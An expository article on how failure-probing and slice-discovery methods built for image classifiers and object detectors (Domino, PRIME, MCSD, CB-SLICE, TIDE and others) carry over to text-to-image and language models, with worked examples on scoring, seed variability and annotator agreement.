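# How failure-probing methods built for classifiers carry over to large generative models

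## What counts as a failure, and what changes when a model generates?

Failure probing means searching for inputs on which a machine-learning model goes wrong and sorting the errors into types that a developer can act on. Researchers built many of the standard methods for models that recognise things in photographs. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022) surveyed 29 such tools, the oldest from 2009. The tools all rely on having a correct answer already recorded for every test item, so finding errors takes little more than comparing the model's output with that answer. Models that generate images or text rarely have such answers to be checked against. How much of the older toolkit still works on them depends on what counts as a failure and on which parts of the toolkit require recorded answers.

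### Four types of model

A classifier takes an input, such as a photo, and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every label. An object detector takes an image and returns any number of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so it has to locate objects as well as label them.

A text-to-image model takes a written prompt and returns a new picture. The widely used diffusion models start from random noise and turn it into an image over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. A language model takes text and returns text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls that draw. At temperature zero, the most likely token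 should "at least theoretically" come out every time, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025).

### A definition with blanks in it

Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, give a definition of failure meant to cover classifiers and generators alike. A model fails under concepts *C* when

$$\Delta\big(m(y_{\text{human}}),\, m(y)\mid C\big) > \epsilon$$

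Here *y* is the model's output, *y*<sub>human</sub> is the output that people specified, *m* is a function that scores outputs, Δ is the discrepancy between the two scores, and ε is a tolerance of zero or more. The concepts *C* are the test conditions. In Sagar and colleagues' experiments, they include how far a photo is from upright, how dark it is, and which profession a prompt names.

Suppose a photo is labeled "robin", and a classifier gives "robin" a probability of 0.2 and "finch" 0.7. For classification the paper suggests cross-entropy as the discrepancy, which in this case is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label, −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the tester sets ε at ln 2 (about 0.69), the model fails whenever it gives the true label a probability below 0.5, so it fails here. A cruder but very common score is 1 if the top label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A classifier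 that gives "robin" 0.4 and no other label more than 0.3 is right by that score but fails under cross-entropy, because −ln 0.4 is about 0.92, which is above ε. So even when the correct label is not in dispute, what counts as a failure depends on *m* and ε.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "three red birds" and produces a picture of two red birds and one brown one. There is no stored picture to serve as *y*<sub>human</sub>. Sagar and colleagues treat *y*<sub>human</sub> as a person's expectation of what the output should be, and for image generation they suggest a combination of image quality, gender bias and art style. Here, a tester might give one point each for the count, the colour and correct anatomy. A picture that meets expectations scores 3 and this one scores 2, so the discrepancy is 1, which is a failure if ε is 0 but passes if ε is 1. Another tester might score colour bird by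 bird and get a discrepancy of a third, because the formula doesn't specify how to score the picture.

The definition is therefore best read as a template. It is useful because it requires the tester to specify a score and a tolerance, but for a generator those two choices take over nearly all of the label's role in determining what counts as a failure. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are stretching their notation by using *y* both for the labels a classifier produces from inputs and for the new data a generator produces from latent variables.

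### Where, how and why

A single failure, such as one brown bird in one picture, may be an accident. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) distinguishes individual failures from systematic ones, which are patterns that a sentence can describe well enough to produce new cases. One example is "ignores quantifiers", where a shelf with a few books and a shelf with many books come out looking alike. An error slice is a describable group of inputs on which a model does clearly worse than on the rest, and slice discovery is the automatic search for slices that nobody named in advance.

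*Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) asked five open text-to-image models for between 2 and 30 of some everyday object. For requests of two to eight, asking for more objects from the same starting noise produced more in 80–99% of the pairs of images whose object counts differed. For requests of twelve to thirty, the models drew exactly the requested number in only 0–21% of images. "Prompts that ask for more than ten of something" is therefore an error slice. A picture with the wrong number of birds is part of that pattern if the prompt asked for twelve, but may not be part of any pattern if it asked for three.

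That slice shows where a model fails, meaning on which inputs. How it fails is a separate question about the outputs, which might show too few birds, too many, or two fused into one. Fraternali and colleagues found the same division among 29 tools for vision models. Some tools stress "input characterization", in which people annotate test images with properties such as object size or occlusion and look for those associated with errors. Others stress "error categorization", in which people sort errors by type, such as confusing two classes or putting a box in the wrong place. Eight of the tools do both.

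Neither answer gives a cause. To find one, Fraternali and colleagues point to interpretation techniques, which examine a model's inner layers and fall outside their survey. A cause can also come from a theory of the process. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) propose that the requested objects compete for a limited number of places in the picture, and that two objects in one place merge. If *n* objects land at random in *M* places, the expected number that vanish is roughly *n*(*n* − 1)/2*M*. With 100 places, a request for 5 birds loses about 0.1 of a bird on average and a request for 20 loses about 1.8, so the shortfall grows about eighteenfold when the number of birds grows fourfold. The theory predicts that an orderly layout should help, and prompts that asked for a grid did score higher than prompts that asked for a scene or a random arrangement (0.45 against 0.31 and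 0.32, on a scale where 1 is a perfect count). This result is consistent with the theory but, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, does not rule out other causes. They used a large set of prompts and a counter to find where and how models fail, but finding out why would require interventions on the models.

### What classifier testing gets for free

Tests of classifiers rely on a closed set of labels, one right answer per input, the same output each time an input is repeated, and a test set that people label once and reuse. With generative models, all four are lost, but to different degrees.

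When a classifier has a closed label set, its possible errors are known before testing. A classifier with fifty bird species can mislabel a robin in exactly forty-nine ways, and a table of true against predicted labels has a cell for each. An image generator given the prompt "three red birds" can produce two birds, three birds with five wings between them, or three white birds against a red sky. No label set lists these errors in advance, so someone has to look at the outputs and define the categories.

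When there is one right answer, checking an output means comparing it with that answer. For the bird prompt, cardinals on a fence and three red paper cranes are both right, though the two pictures have almost no pixels in common. Checking generated pictures therefore means testing their properties, and a person, a program or a judge model (a second AI model that does the grading) has to test each one. Even the number of objects can be hard to check. Yue and Vance had people count the objects in 3,088 generated images. On composite pictures with a known number of objects, the counters were exactly right in 83–100% of cases, but on generated crowds, the first two people to count a picture agreed only 50–82% of the time.

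The loss of a **repeatable output** probably harms the older methods most, because they sort inputs into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, gave an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same kind of counting prompt with two seeds. One seed produced 14 correct images out of 16, and the other produced 3. They picked those two seeds as illustrations, so the gap is not typical. In a larger comparison of five seeds, with 480 images for each, accuracy ranged from 28.3% to 41.0%, which is still far more variation than chance would explain.

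A tester can fix the random seed, as Yue and Vance do, so that the same object, prompt and noise always give the same picture. This makes for clean experiments, but users will get other seeds, and the verdict on one picture applies only to that seed. The natural replacement for a single verdict is a success rate, the share of repeated outputs for one input that pass the check. A prompt that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed either always or never if it were run only once.

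Language models have the same problem, and their outputs also often vary at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Servers process a prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, the make-up of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, and rounding then shifts the probabilities slightly. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that requests produced identical tokens when they were sent one at a time with the reuse of stored computation switched off. The variation therefore comes more from the serving system than from the model, so testers who reach the model through someone else's servers still have to deal with it.

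Repetition matters for strong models too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on easy questions. The best five answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every run.

A **labelled test set** can be reused for every later classifier, because a photo labelled "robin" in 2012 still shows a robin. A tester can also reuse the prompt "three red birds", but each new model draws new pictures, and those have to be judged. Yue and Vance paid ten cents an image for their counts. Wadhwa and colleagues generated more than ten million images, too many for people to count the objects in each, so they used three object detectors and had people check a sample of 14,400.

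Automatic checkers also go out of date, which labels mostly don't. GenEval, a benchmark with a fixed detector-based checker, uses prompts with at most four objects. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) compiles counting scores on it, including 0.44 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.89 for the much newer Qwen-Image. A request for three red birds has become fairly easy to meet. *EPIC* (2026) warns that the benchmark is now largely saturated and that its checker can fail to recognise what current generators draw, so some of the remaining "failures" are the checker's errors.

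Testers sometimes choose generative tasks that can still be graded like classification. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the label set is closed, one letter is right, and the same answer key works for every model. Results are also partly repeatable. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times over its whole question set, and the standard deviation of accuracy stayed between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points. This is weaker than a classifier's repeatability, because individual answers can flip in both directions while the total stays stable. Kelly and colleagues similarly left out image generation to keep the outputs objectively gradable. Tests restricted in these ways don't cover most of what people use these models for.

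### When the check is a person's opinion

Where there is no answer key, people often decide which outputs are failures, and two people may decide differently. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the share expected by chance.

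Suppose two annotators look at the same 100 pictures, each flags 10 as failures, and they give the same verdict on 90.

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **A passes** | 5 | 85 |

Observed agreement is 0.90, but chance alone would produce most of it. Two people who each flagged one picture in ten at random would both flag a given picture with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

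This kappa counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which gives that label to anything from 0.41 to 0.60. McHugh, in a 2012 guide for medical researchers, considers the scale too lenient and would place little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. The table supports the stricter view, since the annotators agree on only 5 of the 15 pictures that at least one of them flagged. However, the same number of disagreements produces a lower kappa when the category is rare. If each annotator had flagged 50 pictures and they had still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes this "kappa paradox" and concludes that one cannot rank studies by their kappas except in broad terms. That caution applies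 here because failures of a good model are rare almost by definition. McHugh sensibly advises reporting percent agreement alongside kappa, and studies should also report the share of outputs that each annotator flagged.

In Wadhwa and colleagues' check, three people counted the objects in each picture. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups of annotators, was 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50, and 0.33 for 76 to 100. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the categories. If it was calculated from the raw counts, 80 against 81 counts as the same disagreement as 80 against 40. But in the most crowded pictures the detectors' counts also correlated only weakly with people's, at about 0.40, and Wadhwa and colleagues treat everything above 50 objects as a stress test rather than a validated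 measurement.

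## How are weak spots found in classifiers?

A labelled test set shows which inputs a classifier gets wrong, but not what those inputs have in common. Suppose a classifier mislabels 21 of 200 robin photos, and most of the 21 show snow. A developer who knew this could collect more winter photos, but a list of file names does not show it. Many of the tools that Fraternali and colleagues surveyed can only find weak spots tied to features that someone has already annotated, such as snow. Later methods search for groups of similar errors without such annotations, and some create new test inputs instead of relying on an existing test set.

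### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the problem a formal statement. It involves a classifier *h*, inputs *X* with true labels *Y*, and *k* slices, which may overlap. The variable $S^{(j)}$ is 1 for inputs that belong to slice *j* and 0 for all others. The classifier has degraded performance on slice *j* if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=1\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=0\big]-\epsilon$$

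Here ℓ is a score for which higher is better, and ε is the smallest gap between the two group averages that counts. (In Sagar and colleagues' definition of failure, ε was a tolerance for a single output.) In their experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy as the score and set ε at 10 percentage points.

A slice discovery method receives the classifier and a labelled dataset, but not *S*. It has to return slicing functions, written ψ, each of which marks some of the inputs as a group. The method succeeds if, for every true slice *u*, at least one function *v* satisfies

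$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta$$

In words, more than a share β of the inputs that the function marks must really belong to the slice.

Suppose 20 of the 200 robin photos show snow. The classifier is right on 8 of those 20 (40%) and on 171 of the other 180 (95%). The gap is 55 points, so "robins in snow" is an error slice. If a method marks 12 photos and 10 of them show robins in snow, its precision is 0.83. That counts as a success if β is 0.8, even though the method found only half of the slice, because the criterion does not measure how much of the slice is missing.

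The formulas also leave out coherence. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that each true slice captures a concept a domain expert would recognise, and they ensure this in their tests by building the slices from existing annotations.

### How Domino works

Domino has three steps. First, it turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. For ordinary photos it uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a photo of a snowy garden should be close to the phrase "a photo of snow".

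The second step sorts the inputs into groups with a mixture model. This model assumes that every input comes from one of several groups (25 in the experiments), and that each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. The fitting procedure alternates between two tasks. It computes how probable it is that each input belongs to each group, and then it re-estimates the centres, spreads and mixes from those memberships. The quantity it maximises is

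$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} \pi_j\; f_j(z_i)\;\big[\,a_j(y_i)\; b_j(\hat y_i)\,\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of input *i*, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. For group *j*, $\pi_j$ is its share of all inputs, $f_j$ is the density of its embeddings, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the shares of each true label and each predicted label within it. The exponent γ is the weight on labels and predictions. If γ is 0, they drop out and the model clusters inputs by appearance alone. A higher γ favours groups in which the classifier makes the same kind of error, at some cost to coherence. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ at 10 and advise users to lower it when slices look incoherent and to raise it when the classifier does not do badly on them.

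In the robin example, the procedure might produce a snow group and a garden group. Both contain only robins, so they have the same true label, but the classifier predicts "finch" for 60% of the snow group and 5% of the garden group.

A snow photo that the classifier got right might have odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the snow group, based on its embedding and the sizes of the groups. Correct predictions make up 40% of the snow group and 95% of the garden group, so the photo's correct prediction multiplies those odds by (0.40/0.95)^γ, or about 0.42^γ. At γ = 1, the odds are still 421 to 1 for the snow group. At γ = 10, the multiplier is about 0.000175, and the odds become nearly 6 to 1 for the garden group.

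Suppose the classifier mistook a garden photo for a finch, and the photo's embedding and the group sizes favour the garden group by a million to one. The prediction multiplies the odds for the snow group by (0.60/0.05)^γ, or 12^γ. At γ = 1 the photo stays in the garden group. At γ = 10 the multiplier is about 62 billion, so the photo moves to the snow group. With a high γ, a group can therefore gain errors that look unlike its other photos and lose correct predictions that resemble them.

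After fitting, Domino keeps the groups whose predicted labels differ most from their true labels. For each label, it takes the absolute difference between the predicted and true shares in the group, then adds up these differences. The total is |0.4 − 1| + |0.6 − 0| = 1.2 for the snow group and 0.1 for the garden group.

The third step describes each slice in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and finds the phrase that best matches the remainder. For example, subtracting the average embedding of robin photos from the average embedding of snowy robin photos should leave mostly snow. For photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia.

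To test all this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a trained classifier and at least one weak slice known in advance. Some slices were weak because they were rare in the training data, some because many of their training labels were wrong, and others because the classifier relied on a correlation that didn't hold for them. For instance, classifiers that look for collapsed lungs can learn to rely on the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition, and then miss collapsed lungs without drains.

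In tests designed to contain slices, Domino found only 36% of them, though earlier methods found at most 23%. For photos, its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

Some of the comparisons also cast doubt on how much each part of Domino contributes. With trained photo classifiers, CLIP was no better than BiT, an embedding model that learned from images alone, although both were far better than the tested classifier's own internal activations. Domino therefore may not need a shared space for images and text to find slices, though it does need one to describe them. The mixture model did about twice as well as the next-best method on rare and mislabelled slices of photos, but on correlation slices it did worse than a baseline that just sorts inputs by their true and predicted labels. That baseline may be a good first check for a suspected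 shortcut like the chest drain.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes a rival method, PlaneSpot, which also fits a mixture model but takes its embeddings from the classifier under test. PlaneSpot appends the classifier's confidence to each embedding. It ranks the resulting groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so that large groups with high error rates come first.

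### Tagging images before looking for errors

Domino and PlaneSpot find a group first and leave somebody, or some program, to work out what its members share. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, reversed the order. They ran a tagging model over every image, which produced tags such as "grass", "black" or "hang", and then measured the classifier's accuracy on the images that carry each combination of up to four tags. A combination counts as a failure mode of a class if it meets three conditions:

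- enough images carry all of its tags (at least 30 in one experiment);
- accuracy on those images is lower than on the whole class by a set margin, such as 30 points;
- every tag is necessary, meaning that removing any one of them raises accuracy by a minimum amount (10 points for pairs of tags, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four).

In one experiment, a classifier was right on 86% of ape photos but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". On images not used in the search for weak spots, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55–56% with any two and 69–73% with any one. Testing on new images matters because the search tries so many combinations of tags. About 100 tags for a class give some four million sets of up to four tags, and some of the sets with enough images will show low accuracy by chance.

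Rezaei and colleagues argue that distance between embeddings is a poor guide to shared meaning. In a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 annotated attributes, a pair of images sharing at least five attributes was further apart in CLIP's embedding space than a random pair 34% of the time. If distance and shared attributes were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. So a cluster in that space will often contain images that do not fit its description.

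PRIME's descriptions matched their images better than Domino's on all three measures in the paper. Those measures rely on CLIP and test whether the descriptions fit the images, not whether they explain the errors. PRIME can only find weak spots that its tagger's tags can express. It will do worse on specialised images such as X-rays unless a suitable tagger exists, and a tag like "white" may refer to the background instead of the animal.

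*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) places HiBug (2023) and its successor HiBug2 (2025) in the same family because both collect readable concepts for a dataset, then check how the model performs on combinations of them.

### Generating new test inputs

All of these methods need a labelled test set that contains the weak slice, but a rare slice, such as orange minivans in a snowy forest, may not appear in one. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, instead generated test images with a text-to-image model. They prompted it for pictures of one class, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and ran an ImageNet classifier on the results. The prompt supplied the label, so nobody had to label the pictures. A captioning model then described the pictures that the classifier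 got wrong. They tested each caption as a hypothesis by generating new pictures from it and comparing the failure rate with that of the plain prompt.

Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the failure rate for flies from 0.48% to 4.11%. The share of flies that the classifier took for bees rose about 500-fold, from 0.0014% to 0.72%. The classifier failed on 6.31% of crayfish in a net, against 0.93% with the plain prompt, and labeled 1.73% of the netted crayfish "chainlink fence". The largest multiples come from very low baseline rates, which take many images to estimate. For one baseline, Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats.

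They also checked real photos from Google Image Search, 30 for each query. The number of flies mistaken for bees went from zero to two when the query included a flower, and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences went from zero to four when it included a net. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the first could easily be chance. The evidence from other generators is stronger. The classifier labelled nine of 30 DALL·E 2 images of flies on flowers as bees, compared with none when the flower was left out.

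Generated pictures also differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. Wiles and colleagues found that 9% of their generated crayfish pictures contained a blue crayfish, whereas an estimated 1 in 10,000 real crayfish is blue. The classifier failed on 8–18% of real ImageNet photos of the same three classes, so the generated pictures were much easier. Even for unambiguous prompts, the generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time, more often than the classifier failed on any of the three plain prompts. Some of the counted failures may therefore have been the generator's. The search also missed Persian cats in snow, which the classifier labelled "snow leopard" five times as often as the green-background cats that the search found.

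*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a method that searches more systematically. The tester lists the properties that matter, and the method writes them into the prompt. For minivans, the properties were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Instead of generating pictures for all of them, the method picked 1,230 prompts that covered every combination of values for any three properties at least once, and generated 16 pictures for each prompt. It then ranks the prompts by the median probability that the classifier gives to the true class, since a median is less sensitive than a mean to a few badly drawn pictures.

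Naming the properties in the prompt greatly improves coverage. In a test with 100 kinds of car, every kind made up at least 0.5% of the pictures generated from PromptAttack's prompts, where an equal split would be 1%. With the plain prompt "An image of a car", the rarest kind made up less than 0.01%.

One weak combination was a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 generated pictures of this scene as snowplows. Changing only one of the properties (size, colour, weather or background) produced this error in at most 3% of pictures, so a search that varied one property at a time would have missed the weakness. A newer classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made the error on only 1% of the generated pictures, which suggests that most of them showed minivans. But on 16 matching real photos that Metzen and colleagues collected, ConvNeXt-B made the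 error on six, and the worst classifiers on eight. The weakness therefore also occurs on real photos, but the generated pictures gave a poor estimate of how much the classifiers differed on it.

The greatest risk of this method is a false alarm. If the generator adds a plough to the minivan, "snowplow" is the right answer, but the method counts it as a classifier error. Metzen and colleagues reduced such mistakes by giving the word "minivan" extra weight in the prompt, but they acknowledge that there is no reliable way to spot the rest without a person or some other authority to check the pictures.

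### Tiny changes to an existing input

An older way to create a test input with a known label is to take a labelled photo and alter it very slightly. A norm-bounded adversarial example for an input *x* with label *y* is an altered input *x* + δ such that

$$\|\delta\|_p \le r \quad\text{and}\quad h(x+\delta)\neq y$$

The norm measures the size of the change. With *p* = ∞, no pixel may change by more than *r*, and with *p* = 2, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed *r*. A typical attack computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's loss. It then moves all pixels a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Wiles and colleagues note that this can produce a wrong prediction with high confidence.

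The method assumes that a change smaller than *r* leaves the true label intact, so the original photo's label can be reused for the altered one without anyone looking at it. This holds only if *r* is small enough. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 per pixel would let an attacker turn every photo into the same grey rectangle, and the original labels would no longer apply. A tight limit makes the assumption safe for most photos, but it also restricts the search to near-copies of inputs the tester already has, so it will never turn a photo of a robin in a garden into one of a robin in snow. A successful attack also doesn't identify an error slice by itself, because the altered photos may have nothing in common that a person could describe.

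### Methods since 2025

Most slice discovery methods pursue coherence only indirectly, by clustering, and researchers have usually measured it by comparing the results with slices that they had defined in advance. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure that needs no predefined slices. They link each input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and count how many of those links stay inside the slice:

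$$MC(\hat S)=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in \hat S} q_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if input *j* is among the nearest neighbours of input *i*, and 0 otherwise. A compactness of 6 means that an average member of the slice has six of its nearest neighbours in the slice with it. The measure follows chains of neighbours, so it can give a high score to a group that is spread out in a long curve, where a measure such as variance would not.

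Their search method, MCSD, gives every input a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,q_{ij}$$

where $l_i$ is the model's loss on input *i* and λ sets the value of compactness relative to loss. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. On 886 public test cases from Domino's benchmark, the share of the ten top-ranked images that belonged to the known slice was as follows (Spotlight is a 2021 method that searches for dense regions of high loss).

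| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Mislabelled slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also scored highest on compactness, as expected of a method that maximises it. The precision figures are better evidence because they come from slices the method was not given. MCSD needs only a loss for each input, so it also works on tasks other than classification. For an object detector on driving photos, it found slices of pedestrians and traffic lights at night. The detector's average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 53.8% on the pedestrian slice and 71.4% on pedestrians overall.

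CB-SLICE tries to explain errors as well as locate them. It works only on concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict human-named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then compute the label from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most influence the labels of misclassified inputs. It then clusters those inputs by their scores on these concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which inputs belong to it.

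In one cluster, the classifier mistook land birds for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the training data were waterbirds. An outside description such as "birds near a lake" would not have revealed this cause, and the classifier correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

On four datasets with known weak slices and jointly trained bottleneck models, CB-SLICE reached a precision of 0.83 to 1.00 on the ten top-ranked inputs, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino and 0.25 to 0.50 for HiBug2. Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE probably does better because it clusters only errors, whereas Domino first has to separate errors from correct predictions. To use CB-SLICE, developers have to train a bottleneck model and need annotations for every concept that might matter, so they cannot run it on an arbitrary classifier from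 another company.

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extend Domino to hospital data, where an X-ray usually comes with a written report and a record of how the machine took it. They embed all three, join the embeddings and fit Domino's mixture model to the result. To describe a slice, they look for words more typical of its reports and records than of those for correctly classified X-rays of the same class.

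Liu and colleagues tested the framework on classifiers with planted weaknesses. For a weakness on rare side-view X-rays, precision on the top ten was 0.62 with images alone, 0.76 with images and machine records, and 0.91 with the records alone. But the records explicitly include the view, so the answer was already in the data. For a spurious correlation with medical devices such as tubes, the best combination scored 0.64, against 0.57 for images alone. The results were worst when the weakness came from wrong training labels. Only three of the seven combinations then beat a baseline without slicing, and with machine records alone more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. They attribute this to the small number of weak examples in their test sets of 300 images. Raising the share of weak examples in the test set from 20% to 30% improved results for every combination, but a hospital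 that audits a classifier on its own patients has little control over that share.

### Do people draw the right conclusions from a slice?

In all of these tests, researchers know the right slices beforehand. A developer does not, and has to work out what is wrong with the model by looking at a group of images. Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can do this. They trained a model to recognise everyday objects in photos and picked five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted only missed objects as errors, not other detector failures such as badly placed boxes.

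For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices, and a baseline supplied four random sets of errors, for a total of 60 slices. The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, participants looked at the top 20 images, with the errors marked in red. They wrote down a group on which they thought the model did badly, ticked the images that belonged to it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, so the study collected 180 hypotheses about where the model did badly.

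Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses, counting one as correct if the model's accuracy on the described group was more than 20 points lower than on the object in general. To find members of a group, such as "broccoli on pizza", they used CLIP to retrieve the photos closest to the description and kept up to 40 that matched it. CLIP favours clear, typical views, so they used it to retrieve the comparison photos too. The model recognised 88% of the broccoli that CLIP retrieved but only 58% of all broccoli, so comparing a group with the whole class would have been unfair. They could not find 15 matching photos for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

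| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Standard error (points) | 6.7 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Images that matched the hypothesis, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

For correct hypotheses, only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. For matching images, both algorithms scored significantly higher than the random errors. Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than the random errors, but about half of the hypotheses they formed from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

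Coherence did not predict which hypotheses were correct. PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's, and across both algorithms, the correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Participants also disagreed with each other. All three gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the algorithms' 40 slices, and they gave three different hypotheses for 30%.

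A coherent slice can mislead because the algorithm selects images for their errors as well as their similarity. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of all robin photos and also on 90% of the 200 that show a bird feeder. Feeders don't make it less accurate, but it still misclassifies 20 feeder photos. An algorithm that looks for similar images with a high error rate can return exactly those 20. Every image in the slice then shows a feeder and every prediction is wrong, so a developer would naturally conclude that feeders confuse the classifier. The 180 correct predictions that refute this are outside the slice. In Domino, a high weight γ can cause this by pushing a correctly classified photo out of a group that it resembles. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so its slices never include correct predictions. PRIME is less prone to this problem because it measures accuracy on all images that carry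 the tags.

Johnson and colleagues recommend treating each description as a hypothesis and testing it on new images that fit the description, whether or not the model gets them right. Their own test used the same pool of photos that the algorithms had searched. A stricter test would use photos the algorithms had never processed, as Rezaei and colleagues did. Johnson's team also suggests tools that let users run such checks while they are still forming a hypothesis, which several participants had asked for. Such a tool could look first for images that contradict the hypothesis. Most existing tools retrieve examples similar to those that prompted it, so they tend to confirm what the user already believes.

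## How are the errors of object detectors sorted?

A classifier can err only by giving the wrong label, but an object detector also has to find the objects, so it can err in more ways. Researchers have sorted these errors into types that a program can assign automatically.

### Boxes, classes and confidence

A detection is a predicted box with its class and confidence score. The test set contains the true boxes and classes. To compare two boxes, a program divides the area they share by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union:

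$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P \cup T)}$$

where *P* is the predicted box and *T* the true one. Suppose the true box around a robin is 100 pixels square, and the predicted box has the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. If the predicted box is 50 pixels off, the overlap is only 0.33.

By the usual convention, a detection is correct if its class is right and its overlap with the object is at least 0.5. Each object can match only one detection. All other detections are false positives, and objects without a match are false negatives.

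### Six types of error

The most widely used scheme is *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox that sorts errors into six types. It uses a second threshold, 0.1, below which a box counts as background.

| Type | Rule | How TIDE corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Overlap of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Changes the class |
| Localisation | Right class, but overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | Moves the box to the true position |
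| Both | Wrong class and overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | Deletes the detection |
| Duplicate | Right class and place, but a higher-scoring detection already matches the object | Deletes the detection |
| Background | Overlap of at most 0.1 with every object | Deletes the detection |
| Missed | Undetected object that no classification or localisation error accounts for | Removes the object from the count |

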